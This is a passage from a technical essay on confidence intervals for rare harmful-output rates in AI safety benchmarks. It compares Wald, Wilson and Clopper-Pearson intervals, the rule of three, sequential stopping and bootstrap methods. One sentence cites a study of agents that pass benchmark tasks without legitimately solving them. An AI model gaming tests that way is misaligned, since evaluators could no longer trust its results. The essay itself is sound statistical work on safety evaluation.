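lies between −1.96 and 1.96, and here the standard error is an estimate. Vidmantas Bentkus and Friedrich Götze proved in 1996 that the distribution of such a ratio also differs from the normal by at most a constant times $\rho/\sqrt n$, where $\rho$ is the moment ratio from the usual theorem. So estimating the standard error does not slow the convergence, and for rare harms the bound still shrinks like $1/\sqrt{np}$.

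When a test finds no harmful output, $T$ has a negative numerator and a denominator of zero, so it is effectively minus infinity. This happens with probability $(1-p)^n$, while the normal distribution gives almost no probability to very large negative values. The largest error in the normal approximation is therefore at least $(1-p)^n$, or 0.549 for the 600 prompts, and improving the constant cannot bring a valid bound below that.

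### Expected counts of 5 or 10

The next table checks the textbook thresholds of 5 and 10 expected harmful outputs against exact coverage, rounded to whole percentages, at a rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Expected harmful count | Items | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson | Uniform-prior Beta |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.6 | 600 | 45% | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 63% | 92% | 98% | 92% |
| 3 | 3,000 | 80% | 97% | 99% | 97% |
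| 5 | 5,000 | 87% | 96% | 98% | 96% |
| 10 | 10,000 | 93% | 96% | 98% | 96% |

At the threshold of 5, a nominal 95% Wald interval misses the true rate in 13% of tests, more than twice the intended 5%. At 10, it misses in about 7%. The Wilson interval contains the true rate in about 96% of tests at both thresholds, so switching to it at 5,000 items gives better coverage than doubling the number of items and keeping the Wald interval.

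Coverage can also fall below its level at the rule's threshold as more items are added. In an example from Brown and colleagues with a true rate of 0.005, Wald coverage rises steadily to 94.5% at 591 items, then falls to 79.2% at 592. It recovers to 94.8% at 953 items and drops to 85.2% at 954. It drops again at 1,279, 1,583 and 1,876 items.

The first drop occurs between 591 and 592 items, where the Wald upper limit for a test that finds exactly one harmful output falls from just above 0.005 to just below it. Tests of this size find exactly one harmful output 15.3% of the time, and at 592 items the intervals from all of those tests stop containing the true rate. The drop at 954 items comes from tests that find two harmful outputs, the one at 1,279 from tests that find three, and so on.

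For small rates, the Wald interval computed from $k$ harmful outputs stops containing the true rate once the expected count $np$ passes about $k+1.96\sqrt k$. Coverage therefore drops at expected counts of roughly 3.0, 4.8, 6.4, 7.9, 9.4 and 10.8, whatever the rate. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the last of these drops comes at about 10,800 items, where coverage falls to about 90.5%. An evaluator who met the stricter rule and then added 800 prompts would get worse coverage.

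Brown and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the coverage the rules can guarantee. Among all rates with an expected count of at least 5, the lowest coverage tends, as $n$ grows, to a value no higher than a certain Poisson probability. They print this probability as 87.5%, although their formula gives 87.0%. For a threshold of 10, the limit is 92.6%, and the true minimum is lower still because coverage drops near an expected count of 10.8.

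Some textbooks apply the rule to the observed count instead, which lets an evaluator check it. But selecting tests by their result changes the coverage. In the 600-prompt example, about one test in 2,600 produces five or more harmful outputs and so passes, and the Wald interval from every such test lies entirely above the true rate.

### Where the Wilson interval is weak

The Wilson interval's coverage also oscillates, as it must for any interval based on a whole-number count. Thulin calls this its main drawback and notes that the swings become wild when the true rate is near 0 or 1. For rare harms, coverage is lowest, at about 84%, when the expected number of harmful outputs, $np$, is just below 0.18. At that point, the interval contains the true rate only if the test finds no harmful outputs. About 15% of tests find exactly one, which puts the lower limit slightly too high. When $np$ passes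 0.18, the interval from a single harmful output includes the true rate, and coverage jumps to nearly 99%.

Coverage then has smaller dips, to about 89% near an expected count of 0.55 and 92% near 1.02. The 600-prompt test has an expected count of 0.6, just past the first of these dips, and its Wilson coverage is 98%. With 540 prompts, it would be 90%. An evaluator who doesn't know the true rate can't choose a number of prompts that is sure to avoid the dips, so the 98% is partly luck, and it is fairer to describe coverage for a test this small as roughly 84% to 99%.

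Unlike the Wald misses, these misses overstate harm. After a count of zero, the Wilson upper limit corresponds to 3.84 expected harmful outputs, so the upper limit is never too low when the expected count is below about 3.8. Every miss in that range comes from an unusually high count. Such a miss can still mislead someone who wants to show that a model exceeds an allowed rate, but it won't make a dangerous model look safe.

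Brown and colleagues describe a modified Wilson interval that removes the dips in coverage nearest to 0 and 1. For more than 40 items, they mainly recommend the Agresti-Coull interval, which adds about two harmful and two harmless outputs to the counts and then applies the Wald formula. In the 600-prompt test, this interval contains the true rate 99.7% of the time, so it is conservative there.

An evaluator who needs at least 95% coverage guaranteed at every rate should use Clopper-Pearson and accept a wider interval. McGrath and Burke calculate that Clopper-Pearson needs about 40% more items than the Wald or Wilson interval to reach the same relative precision. At a rate of 1 in 1,000 and a margin of 40% of the rate, it needs 34,000 items and the others need about 25,000. Thulin proposes a compromise that keeps the Clopper-Pearson formula but raises the 5% error level until coverage averages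 95% over a chosen range of rates, which gives up the guarantee. In Thulin's example, 4 of 96 vaccinated children caught influenza, and the adjusted interval of 1.3% to 9.8% is only slightly narrower than the ordinary one of 1.2% to 10.3%.

### Whether relative precision makes the choice irrelevant

McGrath and Burke make the best case for not worrying much about any of this. They argue that an interval is useful only if its margin is small compared with the rate itself. A margin of 5 percentage points may be fine for a rate of 10%, but it is useless for a rate of 0.1%. They therefore fix the relative margin $\epsilon_R$, the margin divided by the rate, and solve the Wald formula for the sample size. Multiplying the result by $p$ gives

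$$np=\frac{1.96^2(1-p)}{\epsilon_R^2}.$$

When $p$ is small, choosing a relative margin is the same as choosing the expected number of harmful outputs. The results below are for a rate of 1 in 1,000.

| Relative margin | Expected harmful count | Items | Wald coverage |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 75% | 6.8 | 6,800 | 90.4% |
| 50% | 15 | 15,000 | 93.3% |
| 40% | 24 | 24,000 | 93.1% |
| 30% | 43 | 43,000 | 94.7% |
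| 20% | 96 | 96,000 | 95.0% |
| 10% | 380 | 380,000 | 95.0% |

Coverage is the same to one decimal place at true rates of 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 when the number of items increases tenfold at each step. Wald coverage settles near 95% when the expected number of harmful outputs is roughly 40 to 100. McGrath and Burke recommend relative margins between 10% and 50%, and find that the Wald, Wilson, Clopper-Pearson and Agresti-Coull intervals perform similarly at those margins. When a sample is small enough for the Wald interval to fail badly, it is too small to estimate the rate usefully with any method.

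The paper's own comparison still clearly favours the Wilson interval. For coverage to stay within 1 percentage point of 95% and the relative margin to stay below 50% at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the Wilson interval needs 26,000 items, the Wald interval 74,000 and Clopper-Pearson 100,000. Clopper-Pearson needs the most because it keeps covering the true rate too often. With a tolerance of 2 points and a relative margin of 75%, the Wilson interval needs 7,500 items and the Wald interval 28,000. In this second case, the margin requirement determines the Wilson figure, not poor coverage.

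The argument also assumes that the evaluator wants to estimate the rate. Many safety tests only need to show that the rate is below some limit, and a very imprecise estimate can be enough for that. If 3,000 prompts produce three harmful outputs, the margin is larger than the estimated rate, so McGrath and Burke would call the interval unacceptable. But its Wilson upper limit is 0.29%, which is low enough to rule out a rate of 1%. Coverage at small expected counts matters a great deal for this kind of test.

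### The disagreement over the central limit theorem

Two papers on evaluating language models reach different conclusions on the same question. Miller recommends computing standard errors from the central limit theorem when a test has many questions. Some evaluation software instead estimates them by bootstrapping, or drawing repeated samples from the observed scores, which Miller considers unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated.

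Miller's advice is reasonable for the scores in its worked examples, which range from 63% to 88% for two fictional models on three real benchmarks. The smallest benchmark has 164 questions, so a model that gets 83.6% of them right gets about 27 wrong. Judging by the counts in McGrath and Burke's table, a Wald interval there should be close to its stated coverage. But "a large number of questions" by the standard of these benchmarks can be too few for a harm that occurs once in a thousand outputs.

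Bowyer and colleagues tested the advice by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), which made 80,000 datasets in all. They computed several intervals for every dataset and checked whether each contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained it 92.5% of the time. Bootstrap intervals also contained it less often than their stated level, while the Wilson interval and the uniform-prior Beta interval came close to that level even with very few questions. They judge the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide in practice and recommend either the Wilson or the Beta interval.

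The 92.5% is an average over all rates from 0 to 1, which hides where the failures occur. If the true rate is uniformly distributed, every count from 0 to 100 is equally likely. Two of those 101 counts, 0 and 100, give a Wald interval of zero width that never contains the true rate. These two counts alone would lower an average of 95% to 93.1%, about three quarters of the shortfall in the simulation. So most of the shortfall comes from extreme rates, and the Wald interval does fairly well at the large majority of rates.

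Averaging over all rates hides poor coverage at small rates more as tests get larger. With 600 items, only 2 of the 601 possible counts (0 and 600) give a zero-width interval, and average Wald coverage is a little above 94%. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, coverage is only 45%. A method whose intervals always missed true rates below 0.001 but had 95% coverage elsewhere would still average 94.9%. An evaluator who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that 600 items are enough.

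Averaging also favours the uniform-prior Beta interval because the simulation draws its rates from the distribution that this interval assumes, which guarantees an average coverage of 95% at any sample size. Bowyer and colleagues also tried rates concentrated around 17%, 50% and 83%, and fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. The lowest failure rate among those fixed rates is 5%, which gives five expected failures in 100 questions. None of these experiments shows how the intervals perform at a rate of one in a thousand, where the uniform-prior interval does worse than the Wilson interval in the 600-prompt test.

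Average coverage is still a sensible criterion if its weights match the rates an evaluator expects to meet. Thulin suggests weighting by the Jeffreys prior when the rate is probably close to 0 or 1. That prior puts only 2% of its weight below 0.001, so someone testing for rare harms would need a weighting much more concentrated near 0, or would do better to calculate coverage at the rate that matters.

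Bowyer and colleagues argue that evaluators gain nothing by first deciding whether a test is large enough to rely on the central limit theorem, because the alternatives are just as easy to compute, no worse with many questions and much better with few. They agree that the theorem is usually good enough when its assumptions hold, but add that a large benchmark often consists of small parts. In the AILuminate benchmark, for example, Wald coverage at the 0.1% limit for the top grade is 94% over all 12,000 private prompts. Within one hazard category, if the prompts are spread evenly, Wald coverage is 63% and Wilson coverage is 92%.

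Miller's approach has the advantage that one formula, with small changes, handles fractional scores, related questions and comparisons between two models on the same questions. The Wilson formula covers none of these cases, and the simulation for single rates doesn't test them. Miller also asks authors to print the number of questions beside each score. If the score is yes/no and the items are independent, a reader can use those two numbers to work out how many outputs were harmful and compute a Wilson interval, even if the paper reports a different one.

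For a single harmful-output rate, though, Bowyer and colleagues have the better argument, and it is stronger than their figures suggest. When the true rate is 1 in 1,000, Wald coverage can still be near 90% even with 10,800 items.

### Official guidance and current practice

A call for confidence intervals, like those in the proposed Canadian and NIST guidelines, doesn't specify which interval to use. An evaluator could meet such a requirement with a Wald interval that contains the true rate only 45% of the time. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2) is a first public draft about testing language models and agents, and was open for comment until March 31, 2026.

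In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST instead recommends generalized linear mixed models, a type of regression that can estimate both the difficulty of each question and the performance of each model. NIST illustrates the method with tests on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It suits ordinary accuracy scores, where most questions yield some right and some wrong answers, but a test with one or two harmful outputs contains very little information about which prompts are more dangerous.

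NIST's older statistical advice applies more directly to rare harms. Its Technical Note 2119 (2020), on estimating probabilities of detection or identification, covers the Wald, Wilson and Agresti-Coull intervals for large samples. It also includes a separate Poisson adjustment for rare events, and the Clopper-Pearson and Bayesian intervals.

Some recent papers already use the Wilson interval. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) use it for the share of responses that a judge model labelled unsafe on AILuminate and on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. They took one response per prompt, which fits the binomial formula. Versions of the open model OLMo 3 gave unsafe final answers to between 3.0% and 55.7% of the SORRY-Bench requests, so the choice of interval matters less there than it would at a rate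 of 1 in 1,000.

The choice between Wilson and Wald intervals matters more in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026), which studies agents that pass benchmark tasks without legitimately solving them. The paper chooses Wilson partly because many of the observed rates are close to zero. *Membrane* (2026), a paper on defending agents against harmful requests, applies the Wilson interval to guards that admitted none of 320 harmful prompts and still gets an upper limit of 1.2%.

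## A test that finds no harmful outputs

A clean test, meaning one that finds no harmful outputs, still limits the true rate, and the exact limit takes one line of algebra.

### The exact limit and the rule of three

If the harmful-output rate is $p$ and the items are independent, the chance that all $n$ outputs are harmless is $(1-p)^n$. The exact one-sided 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

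$$(1-p_U)^n=0.05,\qquad p_U=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

Any rate above the upper limit would produce a clean test less than 5% of the time. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is −2.996, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ for small $p$, so the limit is about $3/n$. For 600 clean prompts, the exact limit is 0.498% and the approximation is 0.5%. Such a test supports the claim that the rate is below about 1 in 200, but not that it is below 1 in 1,000, since more than half of 600-prompt tests at a rate of 1 in 1,000 would come out clean.

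Statisticians call the approximation the rule of three. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) traces it to a 1981 article by Louis and a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand imagined a new X-ray contrast agent that had caused no serious reactions in its first 167 patients. The old agent caused serious reactions in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. The rule puts the upper limit on the new agent's risk at 3/167, or 1.8%. That is twelve times the known risk of the old agent, so the clean record doesn't show that the new one is safer.

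In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons for series of more than 30 patients. They called $3/n$ the "maximum risk", but that is too strong, because a procedure with exactly that risk would still produce no adverse events in 5% of series of $n$ patients. For very small samples, Browne proposed $3/(n+1.7)$ in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems Comments and Replies*. This formula stays within about 1% of the exact limit for three or more items, though with hundreds of items it barely differs from $3/n$.

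### Limits from other methods

The last column of the table gives the chance that a 600-prompt test finds no harmful outputs if the true rate equals the limit. For a 95% upper limit, this chance should be no more than 5%.

| Method | Upper limit at zero | With 600 items | Chance of a clean test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wald | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Jeffreys prior, one-sided | $1.9/n$ | 0.32% | 14.7% |
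| Uniform prior, one-sided | $3.0/n$ | 0.50% | 5.0% |
| Exact, one-sided | $3.0/n$ | 0.50% | 5.0% |
| Clopper-Pearson, two-sided | $3.7/n$ | 0.61% | 2.5% |
| Wilson, two-sided | $3.8/n$ | 0.64% | 2.2% |

The Clopper-Pearson limit is higher than the exact one-sided limit only because a two-sided interval allots half of its 5% error to the lower end. The Wilson interval also looks conservative here, but only when it is two-sided. A one-sided 95% Wilson limit replaces 1.96 with 1.645 and is $2.7/n$, and a model with that harmful-output rate has a 6.7% chance of producing no harmful outputs in the test.

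An evaluator should choose between one-sided and two-sided limits before the test. Intervals no longer have 95% coverage if the evaluator normally reports two-sided Clopper-Pearson intervals but switches to $3/n$ after a clean result. If the expected harmful count is just above 3, the interval misses the true rate in the 5% of tests that are clean and in another 1.2% that find eight or more harmful outputs. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using the two-sided share of the error for the upper limit even when the count is zero.

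If all the outputs in a test are harmless, the lower limit on the harmful-output rate is zero, however many outputs there are. Nazeri and colleagues get a lower limit above zero for a single fixed prompt. They search the tree of possible answers for harmful ones and add up the exact probabilities the model assigns to them. The sum can't exceed the true rate for that prompt, provided the harm labels are right.

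### Why the prior matters most at zero

The uniform and Jeffreys priors give limits that differ by more than a third, although statisticians call both "noninformative". With a Beta$(a,b)$ prior and $x$ harmful outputs, the posterior mean is $(a+x)/(a+b+n)$, so $a$ acts like a count of harmful outputs seen before the test. Moving from the Jeffreys prior ($a=0.5$) to the uniform prior ($a=1$) doubles the posterior mean if the test finds no harmful outputs, but raises it by only about 2% if the test finds 20.

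A test that finds no harmful outputs also can't distinguish between very small rates. The chance that 600 prompts produce no harmful output is 94% at a rate of 1 in 10,000 and 99.9% at 1 in a million. The relative weight of those two rates is therefore almost the same in the posterior as in the prior. In the contrast-agent example, Winkler and colleagues lowered $a$ from 1 towards 0 in a symmetric Beta$(a,a)$ prior, and the 95% upper limit fell from 1.8% to values arbitrarily close to zero.

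They conclude that an analyst should use real prior knowledge. Symmetric priors put half their probability on rates above 50%, which is implausible for a contrast agent or for a model that usually refuses harmful requests. For the new agent, they set the prior mean to the old agent's risk, 0.15%, with a 95% chance that the new risk is below 0.75%. The Beta distribution that fits both judgements has $a=0.042$ and $b=27.96$. After no events in 167 patients, the upper limit is 0.11%, about a sixteenth of the rule-of-three figure.

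This prior is much more optimistic than an analyst would expect from its two inputs. About two thirds of its probability lies below a rate of one in a million, because a Beta distribution with such a small $a$ is concentrated near zero. An analyst could accept both judgements and still reject that implication, and 167 patients are too few to test it. The same problem would arise if a developer used a predecessor's record as the prior for a new model. When parties who disagree about the model need a pass/fail decision, the exact limit is the better choice because neither side has to accept the other's prior.

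Winkler and colleagues have a stronger objection to using an upper limit as an input to further calculations. Smith, a co-author, had a newborn daughter who was the first to test positive for a rare metabolic disorder in a screening program with about 13,000 correct negatives. If the false-positive rate is set to its upper limit of 3/13,000, Bayes' rule gives her a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. If it is set to 1/14,000, the posterior mean from a prior based on expert advice, the chance is 5.3%. The supposedly conservative limit made the disorder look less likely. Likewise, if a safety filter had no false alarms in testing, using the upper limit would probably understate the chance that a flagged request is harmful.

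Adding limits causes a different error. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining rule-of-three limits makes the result too pessimistic. Suppose an evaluator finds no harmful outputs from 600 chat prompts and none from 600 coding prompts, and wants a limit on the sum of the two rates. Each rate has a limit of 0.5%, so adding the limits gives 1.0%. But the chance of finding no harmful outputs in either set depends almost entirely on the sum of the rates. That chance falls to 5% when the sum is 0.5%, so the correct limit is 0.5%.

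### Planning a pass/fail test

A clean test shows with 95% confidence that the rate is below a threshold $p_0$ if

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p_0)}.$$

For a threshold of 1 in 1,000, this means 2,995 items. A tester can also allow up to $c$ harmful outputs, but then needs enough items that a model exactly at the threshold would produce $c$ or fewer at most 5% of the time. Allowing one harmful output at the same threshold takes 4,742 items.

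These plans all protect the public equally well, since a model whose harmful-output rate is at the threshold passes each of them at most 5% of the time. They differ in how often a model passes when its true rate is below the threshold.

| Harmful outputs allowed | Items | Passes at half the threshold | Passes at a tenth |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,742 | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6,294 | 39% | 97% |
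| 5 | 10,511 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 12 | 19,439 | 82% | over 99.9% |

A test that allows no harmful outputs needs the fewest items, but it fails 78% of models whose true rate is half the threshold. A model needs a rate of about 1 in 58,000 to have a 95% chance of passing. Failing this test is therefore weak evidence that a model exceeds the threshold. A developer who expects a rate near 1 in 10,000 has a much better chance of passing if the test allows one harmful output. A developer who expects a rate of half the threshold needs nearly 20,000 items for a good chance of passing.

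With the Jeffreys limit instead of the exact limit, a test that finds no harmful outputs would need only about 1,920 items. The reduction comes entirely from the prior, and a model whose true harmful-output rate is exactly at the threshold would pass almost 15% of the time.

AILuminate's 12,000 private prompts are enough for a test that allows a few violating responses. If the prompts were independent draws, a system could produce up to six violating responses and we could still be 95% confident that its true rate is below 0.1%. With seven to eleven, its observed rate would be below 0.1%, but the upper confidence limit would not. A system with a true rate of 0.05% would produce six or fewer about 61% of the time.

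### A published score of 100%

The election-integrity test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one language model, has 300 prompts that violate the company's usage policy. Without a system prompt, the model responded harmlessly to 99.67% (± 0.66%) of them. With the claude.ai website's system prompt, it responded harmlessly to 100%, and Anthropic reports no margin of error.

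The first result is consistent with one harmful response in 300. The Wald margin for that count is 0.65%, and a small-sample version based on Student's t distribution rounds to the printed 0.66%. The printed interval for the harmful-output rate runs from −0.33% to 0.99%. The table shows both results recomputed, assuming one response per prompt and independent prompts.

| Setting | Harmful responses | Printed upper limit | Exact one-sided limit | Clopper-Pearson, two-sided |
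|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No system prompt | 1 of 300 | 0.99% | 1.57% | 1.84% |
| Claude.ai | 0 of 300 | none | 0.99% | 1.22% |

The printed upper limit for one harmful response equals the exact upper limit for zero. Neither result is enough to show that the true rate is below 0.9%. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the claude.ai test would need about ten times as many prompts, with no harmful responses. Anthropic based the prompts on patterns in real usage, but the card doesn't describe them as a random sample, so the limits apply only to prompts like these.

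The earlier Claude Mythos 5 scored 100% on the same requests without a system prompt, but this does not show that Mythos 5.1 is worse. If two models have the same harmful-output rate and produce one harmful response between them on equally large tests, each is equally likely to have produced it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, says that model's election results are slightly lower than Claude Opus 5's but within the margin of error. Opus 5's score on the harmful requests is also 100%, but the earlier card reports it without a margin of error, so readers have to calculate one to check the comparison.

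For child safety, the earlier card reports harmless rates of 100% for several models but no item count. Readers can't calculate an upper limit on the harmful rate without that count, because the limit would be 3% with 100 responses but 0.03% with 10,000. They can't reliably work out the count from the margins for Fable 5.1 either. If its scores are independent yes/no labels, 99.90% (± 0.15%) implies about 1,900 responses without a system prompt, while 99.98% (± 0.05%) implies more than 4,000 on claude.ai. Either the tests differed in size or the margins come from some other calculation.

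*Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that medical studies finding no adverse events also commonly report no confidence interval, and that the usual approximate methods fail in such cases. If evaluators followed Miller's advice to print the number of questions beside each score, readers could work out the missing intervals themselves.

### Adding items until the model passes

All of these limits assume that the tester fixed the number of items in advance. Nazeri and colleagues plotted Clopper-Pearson limits as they drew more answers to one prompt, and the limits jumped when harmful answers appeared. The one-sided upper limit rises from $3.0/n$ to $4.7/n$ at the first harmful output, then falls again as harmless outputs accumulate. A tester who watches the limit can keep testing until it drops below the threshold.

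Suppose the true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000. A tester plans to pass the model if 2,995 items produce no harmful outputs, but extends the test to 4,742 items after one harmful output, to 6,294 after two, and so on along the planning table. Each step alone has a 5% error rate. The chance that the model passes at some point is 7.6% with one extension and 12.8% if the tester allows up to five harmful outputs. The chance keeps rising slowly with further extensions, and with no limit on the number of items, the model is certain to pass eventually.

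Discarding each failed test and drawing 2,995 new prompts is worse, because the same model then has a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

A tester can stop at any point before the first harmful output without raising the rule-of-three limit's error rate above about 5%. The limit falls below the true rate $p$ only if the clean run lasts longer than about $3/p$ items, which has a 5% chance. Decision Science News simulated testers who stopped halfway to the first defect, with true rates of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003, and almost all of the upper limits were above the true rate. The theoretical share is 99.75%, because a limit is too low only if the first defect comes after more than $6/p$ items. The error rate rises only when the tester continues testing after a harmful output.

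A tester who wants the option to continue after one harmful output can plan for it in advance by splitting the 5% error rate between two stages. For a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the model passes if the first 3,688 items produce no harmful outputs. If they produce exactly one, the test continues to 4,992 items, and the model passes if no more appear. Across both stages, a model at the threshold passes at most 5% of the time. Passing at the first stage takes 23% more items than a fixed test that allows no harmful outputs, and passing at the second takes 5% more than a fixed test that allows one. A model with a tenth of the threshold rate passes about 91% of the time, usually at the first stage.

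Protection at every possible stopping point requires more test items. One method treats the test as a series of bets against a candidate rate, at odds that would be fair if that rate were true. If it is true, a bettor who starts with one unit and can't go into debt has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units, by Jean Ville's 1939 inequality. The tester can therefore check after every item and rule out any rate against which the bets reach 20 units.

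The bets have to favour some alternative rates over others, so the choice of weights matters, as the choice of prior did. With Jeffreys weights, ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 8,060 items with no harmful outputs, 2.7 times as many as the fixed test. With uniform weights, it takes about 12,400. If the tester puts half of the stake on a rate of exactly zero, a test with no harmful outputs needs no more than 3,688 items, and the other half of the stake can still be bet after a harmful output.

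## Multiplier-bootstrap intervals for twenty harm categories

Benchmarks usually report several harmful-output rates, one for each category of harm. AILuminate, for example, has twelve hazard categories. Suppose an evaluator scores each of 600 outputs on 20 categories, such as violence, hate speech and privacy breaches, and the true rate in each category is 0.5%, so each has three expected harmful outputs. If failures in different categories are independent, 20 separate 95% intervals would all contain their true rates in only 36% of tests ($0.95^{20}$), even if each interval had exactly 95% coverage. The evaluator needs simultaneous intervals, which all contain their true rates in 95% of tests.

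The multiplier bootstrap is a popular way to build confidence intervals for several categories at once. It simulates sampling error from the observed scores, so it accounts for correlation between categories without a formula for it. But for a single rate, the usual version only reproduces the Wald interval.

### The algorithm for one rate

Write $Y_i$ for the score of output $i$, which is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 otherwise.

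1. Compute the observed rate $\hat p$ and each output's deviation from it, $Y_i-\hat p$.
2. Draw an independent random number $e_i$ for each output from the standard normal distribution. These numbers are the multipliers.
3. Multiply each deviation by its multiplier and add up the results:
$$W^*=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n e_i\,(Y_i-\hat p).$$
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times, with the same scores and new multipliers.
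5. Find the value $c$ that exceeds 95% of the simulated $|W^*|$, and report $\hat p\pm c/\sqrt n$.

The simulated values of $W^*$ stand in for the unknown error $\sqrt n(\hat p-p)$. Their distribution needs no simulation, though. Once the scores are fixed, $W^*$ is a weighted sum of independent normal variables, so it is exactly normal with mean zero. Its variance is the average squared deviation. With $X=n\hat p$ harmful outputs, this is

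$$\frac1n\left[n\hat p(1-\hat p)^2+n(1-\hat p)\hat p^2\right]=\hat p(1-\hat p).$$

Therefore $c=1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)}$, and the interval is the Wald interval. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2019) note in *Improved Central Limit Theorem and bootstrap approximations in high dimensions* that, more generally, Gaussian multipliers give a normal distribution with the covariance matrix of the observed data. The simulation only adds noise, and with 2,000 repetitions the interval's width typically differs from the Wald width by about 2%.

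In the 600-prompt test at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the bootstrap interval has 45% coverage, the same as the Wald interval. If that test finds one harmful output, each simulation still draws 600 random multipliers, but the one attached to that output accounts for 99.8% of the variance of $W^*$.

### Why every bootstrap collapses at zero

If none of the outputs in a test are harmful, every deviation $Y_i-\hat p$ is zero. $W^*$ is then zero in every repetition, whatever the multipliers are, and the interval shrinks to a single point.

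The ordinary bootstrap has the same problem. It draws $n$ scores at random, with replacement, from the $n$ observed scores, computes the rate in this new sample, and repeats. The simplest interval runs from the 2.5% to the 97.5% quantile of the simulated rates. If all the observed scores are 0, every new sample consists of zeros too, and the interval shrinks to the single point 0. No method that only redraws or reweights the observed scores can produce a harmful output that the test didn't find, so all such intervals have the same cap on coverage as the Wald interval.

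When the test finds at least one harmful output, the ordinary bootstrap interval differs slightly from Wald's. With one harmful output in 600, the ordinary bootstrap interval runs from 0% to 0.5%, while the Clopper-Pearson interval reaches 0.925%. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the ordinary bootstrap interval contains that rate only when the test finds one, two or three harmful outputs, so its coverage is 44.8%, slightly below Wald's.

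### Multipliers that match the third moment

Normal multipliers don't reproduce the skew of a rare count, but multipliers with a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a third moment, $E[e_i^3]$, of 1 can. The best-known choice, from Enno Mammen, takes the value −0.618 with probability 72.4% and 1.618 with probability 27.6%. The distribution of $W^*$ then has the same skewness as the estimate for $\hat p$ from the observed scores. The ordinary bootstrap also matches this skewness.

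Mammen's multipliers thus correct one flaw in the simulated distribution, but the resulting interval is not necessarily better. The standard construction subtracts the upper and lower quantiles of the simulated error from the estimate. If the error has a long right tail, this moves both limits down, by about half a harmful output for large counts. The Wilson interval instead has its midpoint almost two harmful outputs above the observed count when the count is small. With one harmful output in 600, Mammen's multipliers lower the upper limit from Wald's 0.49% to about 0.28%, which is the wrong direction for a safety evaluator.

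Dividing each simulated error by a standard error computed from the same simulated sample makes proper use of the skewness. But if the test produced only one harmful output, 37% of the ordinary bootstrap's samples don't include it, and their standard error is zero. If the test produced no harmful outputs, the interval has zero width whatever multipliers are used.

The theoretical advantage of matching the third moment has also shrunk. An earlier proof gave multipliers that match it a better error bound than Gaussian ones, but a later proof extended the same bound to Gaussian multipliers. Chernozhukov and colleagues also considered multipliers that are 1 or −1 with equal probability. These have a much better bound if the data are symmetric around their mean, but a harmful-or-harmless score is symmetric only when the harmful-output rate is one half.

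### The maximum statistic

*Gaussian approximations and multiplier bootstrap for maxima of sums* (2012) proposed a bootstrap with Gaussian multipliers to estimate the distribution of the largest error among many averages.

For the 20 categories, write $\hat p_j$ for the observed rate in category $j$ and $\hat\sigma_j=\sqrt{\hat p_j(1-\hat p_j)}$ for the standard deviation of its scores. The largest error, measured in standard errors, is

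$$T=\max_{1\le j\le 20}\frac{\sqrt n\,|\hat p_j-p_j|}{\hat\sigma_j}.$$

Suppose $c$ is the 95% quantile of $T$. If the largest of the 20 errors is at most $c$ standard errors, so are the others. The 20 intervals $\hat p_j\pm c\,\hat\sigma_j/\sqrt n$ therefore all contain their true rates exactly when $T\le c$, which happens in 95% of tests.

The evaluator doesn't know the distribution of $T$, so the bootstrap simulates it. Each output gets one multiplier, which applies to all 20 of its scores. If violent outputs also tend to be hateful, the simulated errors for those two categories are therefore correlated, as the real errors are. The evaluator records the largest of the 20 simulated errors in each repetition and takes the 95% quantile of these maxima as $c$.

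With 20 independent categories and many harmful outputs in each, $c$ is about 3.02. If all the categories always fail together, there is effectively only one rate and $c$ is 1.96. The intervals are up to 54% wider than separate Wald intervals, depending on the correlation between categories.

### What the theorems guarantee

Mathematicians have worked out how far the coverage of such a procedure can be from 95%. Write $d$ for the number of categories. The 2019 paper by Chernozhukov and co-authors proves that the error is at most

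$$C\left(\frac{B^2\log^5(dn)}{n}\right)^{1/4}$$

for both Gaussian and bootstrap values of $c$, where $\log$ is the natural logarithm. The conditions concern the centred scores after any rescaling:

- In every category, the variance lies between two fixed positive constants, $b_1$ and $b_2$.
- The average fourth power of a score is at most $B^2b_2$.
- The scores have thin tails, in the sense that $E\exp(Y^2/B^2)\le2$ for each centred and rescaled score $Y$.

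The constant $C$ depends only on $b_1$ and $b_2$. The theorem allows any correlation between the categories, and $d$ can be far larger than $n$ because the bound depends on $d$ only through its logarithm.

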